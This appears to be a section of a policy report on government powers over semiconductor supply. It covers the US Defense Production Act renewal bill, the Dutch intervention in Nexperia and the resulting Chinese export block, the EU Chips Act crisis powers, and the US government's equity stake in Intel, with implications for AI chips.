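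The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would renew the powers for longer, until September 2031. The House committee responsible for the Act approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but as of August it had no companion bill in the Senate. In June, members also offered amendments to the defence bill. One of these, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would only have changed the expiry year from 2026 to 2031. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. If the modernisation bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

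The bill would tie Title I to a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service says this might limit all priority powers. But the new condition goes into the subsection on controlling civilian distribution, so a court might conclude that ordinary rated orders don't need an emergency. Even if the condition applied to all priority powers, it would be a fairly weak limit for AI, since the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

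A time limit in the same subsection would matter more. The government could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for one year, plus up to 180 days if the president told Congress that the extension was essential. Eighteen months might be enough to get through the worst of a sudden loss of supply, but an AI race could easily last longer, and a new fab takes two to four years. If an administration rationed accelerators for a race and started a fab at the same time, it would have to stop rationing or return to Congress before the fab produced chips.

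The bill would also raise the maximum fine for violating Title I from $10,000 to $100,000, and bar the government from using the Act to buy shares that would give it 15 per cent or more of a company. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study AI and semiconductors, among other fields, and revive a reserve of industry volunteers, whom agencies would train in advance and call up in an emergency. The reserve might help the most with allocating chips, provided that there were safeguards to stop volunteers from favouring their employers.

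## Nexperia: a chipmaker placed under Dutch state control

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, none of which could be used to train an AI model. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government gave itself a veto over the company's decisions, a Dutch court suspended its Chinese chief executive, and China restricted exports from the plant that finished most of its chips. The case matters for AI hardware because AI chip production, like Nexperia's, crosses borders, and no government has authority over all of it.

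Fabs in Germany and Britain make most of Nexperia's wafers. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, then package and test them, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament of 19 November. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of shipments came from one plant in Dongguan in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The company grew out of Philips's semiconductor division. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech bought it in stages between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

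### American pressure and the order of 30 September 2025

In December 2024 the US Commerce Department put Wingtech on its Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to sell it controlled technology. The listing didn't at first cover Nexperia, but in June 2025 American officials warned the Netherlands that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, stayed in his post. DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) cites court papers that quote the warning from minutes of a meeting on 12 June. On 29 September Washington extended the Entity List to firms at least half owned by listed companies, which included Nexperia.

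The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act of 1952. He kept it confidential until others disclosed it on 12 October. In a letter to parliament on 14 October (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), he said he had neither consulted another country nor acted on instructions from one. Many observers doubted this because of the timing. But the order left Zhang in his post, which would be odd if Karremans wanted only to satisfy Washington.

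The minister's own explanation was that Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned that had no connection with Nexperia. According to the second letter, there were also plans to close or shrink the European factories and research sites once enough had been moved. In one example from the court's October ruling, Zhang wanted Nexperia to order up to $200 million of wafers in 2025 from WingSkySemi, a Shanghai wafer maker he controlled, although Nexperia needed only $70–80 million worth.

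Karremans said that Nexperia was the last producer with European capacity for "legacy" chips, meaning simple ones made on older processes. This is hard to accept literally, because Infineon and STMicroelectronics also run European fabs on old processes. The claim holds in a narrower sense, because losing Nexperia's European fabs would have made carmakers depend even more on China. They had designed its parts into their vehicles and needed time to approve replacements.

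The Goods Availability Act was written for "war, threat of war, or related or associated extraordinary circumstances", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*. The Act doesn't define extraordinary circumstances. It also lets ministers act in preparation for an emergency, and the government relied on this power. It claimed that a shortage could follow if the company moved its factories and knowledge abroad, never that one existed in September 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), no minister had used the Act before.

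Such a law could suit a government worried about AI hardware, because it requires no declared emergency or vote and can apply to a single company. European governments have also taken control of companies under newer laws. Germany took control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft after the invasion of Ukraine, and Germany and Poland took over gas companies linked to Russia's Gazprom, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026).

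### The minister's veto and the court's measures

Headlines said that the Dutch state had seized Nexperia, but two different authorities had intervened, and the state acquired no shares.

| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 September 2025 | 1 October 2025 |
| Legal basis | Goods Availability Act | Company law: an inquiry into possible mismanagement |
| Who started it | The minister | Several Nexperia directors |
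| Purpose | To keep chips available in an emergency | To protect the company while judges examine its management |
| Main effect | Power to block or reverse company decisions | A suspended chief executive, a temporary director with the deciding vote, and an administrator who votes nearly all the shares |
| Owner of the shares | Wingtech | Wingtech |
| Position in early December 2026 | Suspended since 19 November 2025 | In force |

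The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for up to a year. *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute* (Mishra, 2025) reports that, in practice, the company needed the government's consent to relocate parts of the business, dismiss executives or take other major decisions. Ordinary production continued, and Karremans could not tell the company what to make or whom to supply first. He rejected reports that the Netherlands had taken "control or power" over Nexperia and described the state as a supervisor. That description slightly understates the state's power, because an owner who needs a minister's permission to move a machine has lost an important part of ownership. But in one respect the order gave the state less power than an American priority order does, because it secured no chips for anyone.

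The day after the order, the directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. The judges suspended Zhang and later transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court's own account, says the shares still belong to Yuching Holding, Wingtech's subsidiary. Yuching has lost only its voting majority, for as long as the proceedings last. The judges left it one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information.

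The government insists that the court case was completely separate from its order, and legally it was. The court applied its own test and says the minister's order played no part in its decision. But in practice the two were closely connected. The directors filed their request one day after the order, and the Dutch state joined the case to explain what public interests were at stake. Wingtech objected to the state's role when it appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in November 2025. It also complained that the judges had made the first rulings in a single day without hearing its side, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*.

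The court's measures took away much more of Wingtech's power than the minister's veto did, and they have lasted far longer. How far a state can go therefore depends on its ordinary company law as well as its emergency laws. Under company law, a court can remove a chief executive within a day if a few directors ask and a judge finds serious doubts about management. But a government can't count on this, because such a case requires willing insiders and real evidence of misconduct. A well-run AI chip firm with a loyal board would give a court much less reason to step in.

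### China's export block and the car plants

On 4 October, before the public knew about the Dutch order, Beijing imposed an export control on Nexperia's Chinese sites. It was formally a licensing requirement, but an unclear procedure and long waits made it work like a ban. Nexperia's plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept delivering, but they had never handled most of the output. Karremans's order required exports from every Nexperia site to continue, but it had no effect on Chinese officials.

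Within weeks, shortages of very cheap parts were holding up car production, as they had in 2021. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz voiced concern and that Nissan cut production at two factories because of the disruption. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and reduced output in the United States and Canada. The Dutch government acknowledged that production at some companies had stopped.

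In late October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, which made the shortage worse. It said the Chinese units had refused to pay for wafers already delivered. Some of the damage therefore came from a dispute within the company and would not have ended when China lifted its export control.

The United States and China, rather than the Netherlands, took the first steps to ease the export block. President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met at the end of October, and on 1 November their governments announced an arrangement for exports to resume. The United States also suspended its new ownership rule for a year. Chinese authorities then began to grant exemptions to Nexperia's customers.

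Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after 50 days. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called China's measures "a show of goodwill" and presented the suspension as a constructive reply. In his letter, the minister gave two further reasons, that Nexperia no longer showed signs of moving assets out and that the court's measures protected the company for the time being. He kept only the requirement that Nexperia inform him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

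Zhang remained suspended and the administrator kept Wingtech's votes, although some news reports said that the Netherlands had handed Nexperia back to its owner. *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025) was corrected because its original version had wrongly implied this.

According to Karremans, the European fabs would soon have been gone without the order. They are still running, but the court's measures would probably have stopped the transfers too, so it is difficult to say how much the order did to protect Europe's supply. The harm from Beijing's restrictions on exports is clearer, though it isn't obvious how much of it to blame on the order. Beijing acted after both the order and the first court rulings, and it let exports resume before Karremans suspended the order. A court case alone might have provoked the same reaction.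 The government seems to have underestimated how much of the supply it wanted to protect depended on a plant over which it had no authority.

The US government would have the same problem if it took over Micron, which makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. A state that controls a company's head office controls its foreign factories only if the local managers and the host government cooperate.

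### One company becomes two

Nexperia's Chinese units stopped following instructions from the head office in Nijmegen in October 2025. Nexperia accuses them of misleading customers, opening unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating corporate seals, which Chinese firms use to make documents binding. In the court's view, the rift severely disrupted the production chain and put deliveries in serious doubt.

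The Enterprise Chamber heard the case again in public in January 2026. On 11 February it ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. It found signs that Zhang had changed strategy without consulting colleagues under the threat of American sanctions, and that Nexperia had stopped honouring its agreements with the ministry. It also found that he had restricted the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal, and that the company had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. The court treated these as reasons for doubt and has not yet made a finding of mismanagement. Bits&Chips' *Court orders probe into governance at Nexperia* reports that the judges also wanted the company's dealings with the ministry examined, so the investigation may reveal something about the government's role too.

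Meanwhile, the Chinese half needed to replace the wafers it had lost, and the Dutch half needed to replace packaging. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reports a claim by the Chinese half's top executive that it reached mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cut-off. State media have an interest in reporting a recovery, but the trade press also reports that the unit has been approving Chinese wafer suppliers and making chips. The Dutch half, which still had wafers, has been adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with India's Tata Electronics, which according to IO+'s *Nexperia builds new production chain in India* (2026) covers packaging in Assam and wafers from a fab that Tata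 is still building in Gujarat.

Both halves could recover partly because their chips are simple. If a takeover split the supply chain of an advanced accelerator, the side without the leading fab would have no second supplier. The result is still awkward for Europe. The Dutch government acted to stop a company whose two halves depended on each other from moving to China, and 14 months later a Chinese company with its own wafers competes with the company in Nijmegen.

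Wingtech also sued in China. In May 2026 a court in Dongguan accepted its suit against Nexperia, two related companies and three executives. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership invoking China's anti-sanctions law* (2026) explains that Wingtech treats the Dutch order and rulings as discriminatory measures against a Chinese company. Wingtech asked for 8 billion yuan, roughly €1 billion, and for the defendants to have the Dutch measures reversed. If they couldn't, it wanted all the shares in Nexperia's main operating company for free.

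In August the same court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). The freeze covers the Dutch side's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries and lasts until August 2029. Nexperia (2026) replied that it doesn't affect daily operations, which is plausible because the Dutch head office had already lost control of those subsidiaries. But it does restrict a settlement, because nobody can formally divide the company by selling or transferring those stakes until the freeze expires or the Dongguan court lifts it.

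On 2 November 2026, the Dongguan court issued an order that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling intellectual property or other assets. Two days later, Wingtech disclosed that Nexperia was suing it in Amsterdam for $2 billion, alleging that Wingtech had built a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejected the claim and said it had not yet received a summons (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

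On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days, and not to use the Chinese court's order against Nexperia or obstruct Nexperia's business. The Chamber called Wingtech's conduct an abuse of law. Breaching most of these orders carries a fine of €5 million per violation or day, up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech said it would appeal. It argues that the ruling has no effect in China and that people who help carry it out there may break Chinese law, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A bank or a buyer with business in both countries could now have to disobey one court to comply with the other.

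The ruling also allows the court-appointed officials to look for investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed a plan called "Two Circles", under which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control. The officials say they are only testing interest in a majority or minority stake, and deny that they are currently preparing a majority sale or trying to divide the company. But they also argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries. If they are right, Nexperia probably can't recover without new owners, whatever the investigation concludes about Zhang.

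### What the dispute cost

Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia's revenue held steady at $2.04 billion in 2025. The $1.18 billion loss on five Chinese subsidiaries it no longer controls equals almost seven months of that revenue. Much of the loss is presumably the subsidiaries' book value rather than cash spent.

Wingtech's net loss rose from 2.8 billion yuan in 2024 to 8.7 billion in 2025, according to The Standard's *Wingtech seeks 8 billion yuan damages in new suit against Nexperia* (2026). The company lost another 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier. By mid-November its shares had fallen more than 70 per cent since the start of the year. Its auditor could not verify 57 per cent of its assets, most of them in parts of Nexperia that Wingtech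 can't access. Each side blames the other for the gaps in the accounts. Nexperia says it gave Wingtech and its auditor extensive information and got nothing useful about the Chinese subsidiaries in return, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

Wingtech's revenue fell by 58 per cent in 2025 to about €3.7 billion, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*, but the dispute explains only part of the fall. Revenue must have been about €8.8 billion the year before, so it fell by about €5.1 billion. Nexperia's sales for a whole year were only about €1.8 billion. Wingtech lost control of Nexperia in October and had to remove it from its group accounts (deconsolidation), so at most a quarter of those sales could be missing from Wingtech's 2025 revenue, which is about €450 million,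 or less than a tenth of the fall.

Yicai Global reports that nine-month revenue for 2026 fell by 93 per cent to 2.1 billion yuan and attributes the fall to the dispute. Revenue must have been about 30 billion yuan a year earlier, so it fell by about 28 billion. Nexperia's nine-month sales are roughly 11 billion yuan, or about two fifths of the fall.

Most of the remainder in both years very likely comes from the sale of another business. Wingtech used to assemble phones and laptops for other brands, and after the American listing it agreed to sell much of that business to Luxshare, a Chinese competitor. That sale had more to do with American policy than with the Dutch government's actions. The dispute probably explains more of the lost profit, because Nexperia was the profitable part of the group and assembly had thin margins. This will matter in any claim for damages, since the Netherlands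 would not owe Wingtech for lost revenue from a business it had sold.

### Wingtech's claim under an investment treaty

Wingtech called the Dutch order "excessive interference driven by geopolitical bias, not by fact-based risk assessment". It says it was a responsible shareholder that kept Nexperia's supply stable, and that Dutch authorities and court-appointed managers discriminated against Chinese investors. In January 2026 it sought international arbitration for damages of up to $8 billion.

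An investment treaty between China and the Netherlands lets investors from one country take the other to arbitration. Wolters Kluwer's analysis, written soon after the suspension, considers three possible claims.

Indirect expropriation is the most serious potential claim. A state can expropriate an investment without taking title to it if its interference causes a "substantial deprivation" of the investor's rights. Tribunals have found this where governments replaced a company's managers or ran its daily business. Karremans's power to block decisions probably does not meet this standard by itself, because he was not known to have used it when the analysis appeared.

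Wingtech could also argue that the Netherlands denied it fair and equitable treatment. This standard protects an investor's reasonable expectations, including that the law will stay fairly stable. But the Goods Availability Act was already in force when Wingtech bought Nexperia. Even if Karremans applied the Act too broadly, a breach of domestic law isn't enough to violate the standard. One tribunal required "a blatant disregard of the applicable law" or bad faith.

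The remaining claim is that the order restricted the free transfer of capital. A limit on moving machines and patents might count as such a restriction if the treaty protects physical assets as well as money, and Wingtech can use the treaty's definition of an investment to argue that it does.

The treaty has no exception for national security. The Netherlands could invoke the general defence of necessity, but it would have to show that there was a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and no other way to prevent it. The court case weakens that defence, because if ordinary company law was enough to stop the transfers, the minister didn't need his order.

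The court case is a problem for Wingtech too, because it actually lost control through the judges' measures, which the government calls independent. A state is responsible in international law for what its courts do, but tribunals rarely hold it liable for a ruling unless the proceedings were seriously unfair. Wingtech can argue that the judges made their first rulings without hearing it, but the Netherlands can answer that Wingtech got a public hearing in January 2026 and lost. The $8 billion also looks too high, since it is nearly twice what Wingtech paid for Nexperia and Wingtech still owns the shares. Techzine reports that legal experts consider full compensation unlikely.

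Only some foreign owners of AI data centres would have this remedy. The Netherlands has no treaty with the United States that lets investors go to arbitration, so an American cloud company whose Dutch data centre came under a similar order would mostly have to rely on Dutch courts. A fund that owned a share of the same data centre could go to arbitration if its home country had such a treaty with the Netherlands.

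### The European Union's unused crisis powers

The European Union had a law for chip shortages when Nexperia's customers ran out. The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, is best known for subsidies, but it also contains emergency powers. Two conditions have to be met before anyone can use them:

- Serious disruption in the supply chain, or serious obstacles to trade, must be causing significant shortages of chips or the materials for them.
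- The shortages must prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products in critical sectors, such as energy, health, transport and defence, badly enough to do serious harm.

If the European Commission believes both conditions are met, it can propose a "crisis stage" to the Council, where the member states' governments vote by qualified majority. The crisis stage lasts at most a year unless the Council extends it. During the crisis stage, the Commission can require chip companies to report on their production capacity and current disruptions. It can also buy chips for critical sectors on behalf of member states if at least two of them ask.

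As a last resort, the Commission can issue priority-rated orders at a fair and reasonable price. These work much like the American ones, and also protect companies from claims by customers who are kept waiting, but they cover far fewer firms. The Commission can give them only to plants with a special status under the Act and to other chip companies that accepted the possibility in return for public money. A company that ignores an order risks a penalty of up to 1.5 per cent of its daily turnover for each working day, or about €400,000 a day for a firm with yearly sales of €10 billion. A company that gives false information can be fined up to €300,000.

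The Council did not activate the crisis stage during the Nexperia shortage. To do so, it would have had to decide whether stopped car plants met the second condition, and the Act's list of critical sectors includes transport but not carmaking. The crisis powers would also have been of limited use. Priority-rated orders to fabs in Europe could have produced more wafers, but the missing step was packaging in Dongguan. The Commission could have tried to buy replacements on behalf of several countries, but carmakers were already bidding for the same parts. Its power to demand information might have helped most, by showing which companies had stocks and which would run out first.

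The priority orders would be even weaker for AI chips, because no plant in the European Union makes the leading accelerators or high-bandwidth memory, so the Commission would have no manufacturer to give such orders to. It could buy accelerators jointly for hospitals or public laboratories, but it would have to wait for supply like Nvidia's other customers.

The Commission has been working on a revision of the Chips Act, usually called Chips Act 2.0, since 2025. The Dutch government named it among its answers to the Nexperia affair, along with support for strategic companies and stronger supply chains. A wider power to issue priority orders would not have got any chips out of Dongguan. A standing duty on companies to report which plants carry out each step of production would most likely have helped, because the Commission can currently compel them to provide this information only once a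 crisis has begun. Funding packaging plants in Europe would do more, but it would mean paying for capacity that costs more than its Asian competitors in every year without a crisis.

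## Intel and the American state as shareholder

The US government became Intel's largest shareholder in August 2025 but promised to vote as the board recommended, whereas the Dutch government had gained a veto over Nexperia's decisions without owning any shares. Intel makes central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run computers and servers, and is the only American company with sizeable advanced logic fabs. By then it had missed most of the demand for AI accelerators, and its plan to make chips for other firms needed more cash than it had.

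### How grants became shares

The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered about $52 billion to companies that built chip plants in the United States. Under President Joe Biden, Intel won up to $7.9 billion for its plants, to be paid as it reached milestones such as finishing construction, according to *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). It could earn another $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making chips for the government. By March 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion, and the Trump administration was withholding the rest.

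On 7 August 2025 President Donald Trump demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. Tan went to the White House four days later and kept his job. On 18 August a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, called Intel's finance chief and proposed exchanging the held-back money for shares. Intel's notes of the call later came out in a shareholder's lawsuit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*, Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the board could refuse, but he couldn't predict the consequences. He also told Intel to consider what a friendly administration could do for it, including with customers, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*. Intel signed the deal on 22 August. Its lawyers now say some negotiation took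 place.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the stock market regulator, sets out the terms.

| Part of the deal | Government's side | Intel's side | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for fabs | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million shares ($20.74 each) | Closed on 27 August 2025 |
| Secure Enclave | Up to $3.175 billion | Up to 158.7 million shares, held in escrow ($20 each) | Released as the payments arrive |
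| Warrant | $20 for each share it chooses to buy | Up to 240.5 million more shares | Only if Intel's share of its foundry business falls below 51 per cent, and only for five years |

Excluding the warrant, the American state's stake in Intel comes to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at an average price of $20.47 a share. That price was 17 per cent below the last market close, according to Puck's *Trump's Intel Intervention Explained*.

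Trump said that the government had paid nothing. If Intel would have received all the grants anyway, he was right, and its other shareholders gave away about $10.7 billion of stock. If it would never have received them, the government bought shares at a discount. The deal was probably closer to a gift from shareholders, because Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs. But Intel got the money at once and no longer had to reach the milestones. Reuters' *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025) reports that Tan said at the time that he didn't need the grant, though a person familiar with the talks later told WIRED that Intel needed the money.

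The government also gave up some of its power over what Intel builds. A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing, lists the conditions that Commerce dropped, including the milestones, the workforce rules and a right to part of each project's cash flow above a threshold. Commerce kept the limits on expanding in certain foreign countries and on spending the money on dividends or share buybacks. Before the deal, it could withhold money if a fab in Ohio fell behind schedule. Now it owns shares that may lose value if that happens, which is a much weaker way to get a fab built.

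### What the shares allow the government to do

The US government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It must vote as the board recommends, except on proposals that would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to keep to it, or damage Intel's relationship with the government. So it can use its votes to defend its own deal, but not to make Intel build a fab, serve a particular customer or reserve chips for the army.

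The warrant is the only part of the deal aimed at keeping chip production in Intel's hands. The Business Times' *How US state capital is reshaping strategic supply chains* argues that government ownership makes it harder for Intel to retreat from manufacturing into chip design, as a purely commercial owner might want. If Intel did so, the warrant would let the government buy 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At Intel's closing price of $62.54 on 1 December 2026, the government would gain about $10.2 billion at the other shareholders' expense, less than 4 per cent of Intel's market value. A board convinced that the foundry was ruining the company would accept that loss, and after August 2030 it could sell the foundry without incurring it.

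The escrow terms contain an odd incentive. If Intel's eligibility for Secure Enclave money ends before it has received everything, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for free and Intel cancels the rest. Let *P* be the share price. By paying for an escrowed share, the government gains *P* − 20 dollars. By letting the programme lapse, it gains *P*/2. The two are equal at $40. When the parties signed, Intel traded at about $25, so on this narrow reckoning the government stood to gain more by not paying. At $62.54 it gains more by paying. (This ignores the value of the chips that Secure Enclave is meant to supply, which was presumably the reason for having the programme.)

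Intel warned its investors that the new shares dilute existing holdings and that a large government stake could put off a buyer or partner. It also warned that other public bodies might now want shares in return for their own grants, that Commerce can change the agreement on its own to comply with later federal laws, and that a court or Congress could decide that the whole transaction was unauthorised. Intel earned 76 per cent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, where it said it might face foreign-subsidy laws or other restrictions as a partly state-owned company. Any foreign business it has lost was too small to stop its total revenue from growing by late 2026.

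### Intel's rise and fall in 2026

Intel's shares peaked at about $142 in late June 2026, nearly seven times the price the government paid. On 30 October they fell 28.6 per cent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). Intel had forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15–16 billion, while analysts expected about $17 billion. Tan blamed a slowdown in personal computers caused by scarce, expensive memory. On this account, the AI boom that raised demand for Intel's server chips also diverted memory from the computers that use its other chips.

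*How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) values all 433.3 million shares at $27.1 billion, using the price on 1 December. This common way of valuing the stake includes shares that were still in escrow. According to Kasanmascheff, Intel released only about 24 million of those in the nine months to late September. Adding the shares issued at closing gives about 299 million, worth $18.7 billion, plus any Intel released in late 2025 or after September 2026. By either count, the shares are worth about three times what the government paid for them.

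It is unclear how much of this is due to the government. Intel's shares rose 5.5 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to Fortune (2025), though that may understate the effect because news of the talks had been out for a week. The shares rose 23 per cent in September 2025, when Nvidia announced that it would invest $5 billion in Intel. The Business Times treats Nvidia's money, and $2 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank, as private capital that the state's investment attracted, but Intel (2025) announced the SoftBank agreement on 18 August, four days before the government's. SoftBank may still have had Washington in mind. *Inside Intel's Tricky Dance With Trump*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, says it invested to curry favour with Trump. Nvidia's motives are harder to judge, because it depends on the same administration for its export licences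 but also had a commercial use for Intel's CPUs.

Most of the rise came later and had little to do with the state's shareholding. AI systems turned out to need many more CPUs than investors had expected, and by spring 2026 Intel couldn't meet demand for its data-centre processors. Its data-centre and AI revenue in the third quarter was 78 per cent higher than a year earlier.

The government's stake has helped Intel most if it attracted foundry customers. Some analysts said in 2025 that without new customers the deal would only leave Intel worse off, because it diluted the shareholders. In May 2026 the Greek finance site Sofokleous10 reported that Apple was in preliminary talks about having Intel make some of its chips, and that Elon Musk planned to use Intel for Tesla's Terafab project. Customers had a commercial reason to talk to Intel, because TSMC was turning orders away. They may also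 have wanted to please the US government as Intel's largest shareholder, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Intel can't expand quickly. One of its new Arizona fabs is running, and the next won't open until 2028.

### Forty companies

By October 2026 the administration had announced or completed ownership deals with 40 companies, according to *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the deals. No agency publishes an official list (Ehsan, 2026, *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*), so other counts differ.

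The Commerce Department's holdings include the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and several quantum computing firms, according to The Cable's *Court challenge threatens Trump’s industrial agenda*. The Pentagon has invested mostly in minerals, taking 15 per cent of the rare earth company MP Materials and 40 per cent of a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. None of the companies named in these accounts designs leading AI accelerators or makes high-bandwidth memory.

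The size of a government's stake is a poor guide to how much control it has. At U.S. Steel, the government has what Trump calls a golden share, which he obtained in June 2025 in return for approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. It lets him veto moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh and closing most plants before mid-2035, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration’s investments in corporate stocks raise fears of ‘crony capitalism’* (2026). The government also appoints a director. A similar golden share in Micron could stop the company from closing an American memory plant, a power the government's Intel shares don't give it over Intel's plants. But the veto would not make Micron produce more memory or sell it to a particular buyer.

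The government obtained the golden share because Nippon Steel needed its approval, and the Intel stake because Intel needed its money. TSMC depended on the government much less. In August 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was considering stakes in other recipients of CHIPS Act grants, the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC executives had discussed handing back their subsidies if the government asked for shares. An official told the paper that the government did not plan to seek shares in companies that were increasing their American investments, such as TSMC and Micron. TSMC's grant was at most $6.6 billion, about 4 per cent of the $165 billion it planned to spend in Arizona, so returning it would have cost the company relatively little. A government that relies on grants to obtain shares will therefore tend to get them from weaker chipmakers, although in a shortage it most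 needs influence over the strong ones.

### A share of chip sales to China

The administration has also taken a share of revenue instead of ownership. In April 2025 it banned exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. In August it allowed them again, on condition that Nvidia and AMD hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China. When it cleared the more powerful H200 in December, it asked for 25 per cent.

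These payments give the government a financial interest in where chips go, though no say over who makes them. If an H200 sold for a hypothetical $30,000, the Treasury would receive $7,500 if the chip went to an approved Chinese customer and no such payment if it went to an American one. If all of the nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that Commerce had approved by May 2026 sold at that price, the payments would total about $6.6 billion. During a shortage, the government would therefore earn money by letting scarce chips leave the country. In practice it earned little or nothing from the H200, because Beijing blocked the purchases, according to Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism*.

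Persuasion also doubts that the charge is constitutional. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a payment that a company must make to export looks very much like one. The government's best defence is that Nvidia could have declined to sell to China, but this is weak because nobody has to export anything, and the ban would mean nothing if it covered only compulsory exports. Richard Paisner, the shareholder who is suing Intel's board, has brought a separate case against Nvidia's directors. Nvidia's lawyers say that the company only confirmed it would follow federal regulations and made no illegal agreement.

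### Did the government have the authority?

Paisner sued Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department in a Delaware court in March 2026. He says the board gave in to extortion and the government had no right to demand shares for grants it had already awarded. Commerce relies on a clause in the CHIPS Act that lets it enter into such "transactions as may be necessary". Courts often read such clauses as letting an agency carry out the tasks Congress gave it, not take on new ones, and Congress had set up a programme of grants and loans. But the original grant agreement already gave the government part of the cash flow from successful projects, so the programme had room for some return to the taxpayer, although owning part of the recipient goes considerably further.

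Intel agreed to its deal with the government, so the steel seizure case of 1952 doesn't settle whether the deal is lawful. The Supreme Court would have had a much harder case if the steel companies Truman seized had agreed to government control under threat of losing their contracts. Paisner has to persuade a court either that the government lacked the power to make the deal or that Intel's directors failed their shareholders by accepting it. A ruling on the directors' conduct alone might let the government keep its shares. If a court cancels the deal, it will also have to decide whether Intel may keep the $5.7 billion.

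The Pentagon's stakes have a different legal basis, or possibly none. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* on Lawfare, says that the department has never stated one and that the likely candidates fail. Much of the money seems to have come from the department's authority to make purchases under Title III of the Defense Production Act. *Forging a Modern Strategic Production Base* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) notes that Title III does not expressly authorise the government to own part of a private firm. Congress has explicitly given some authority to take equity to the Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad, and to the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital. That makes it harder to argue that a general power to purchase includes shares.

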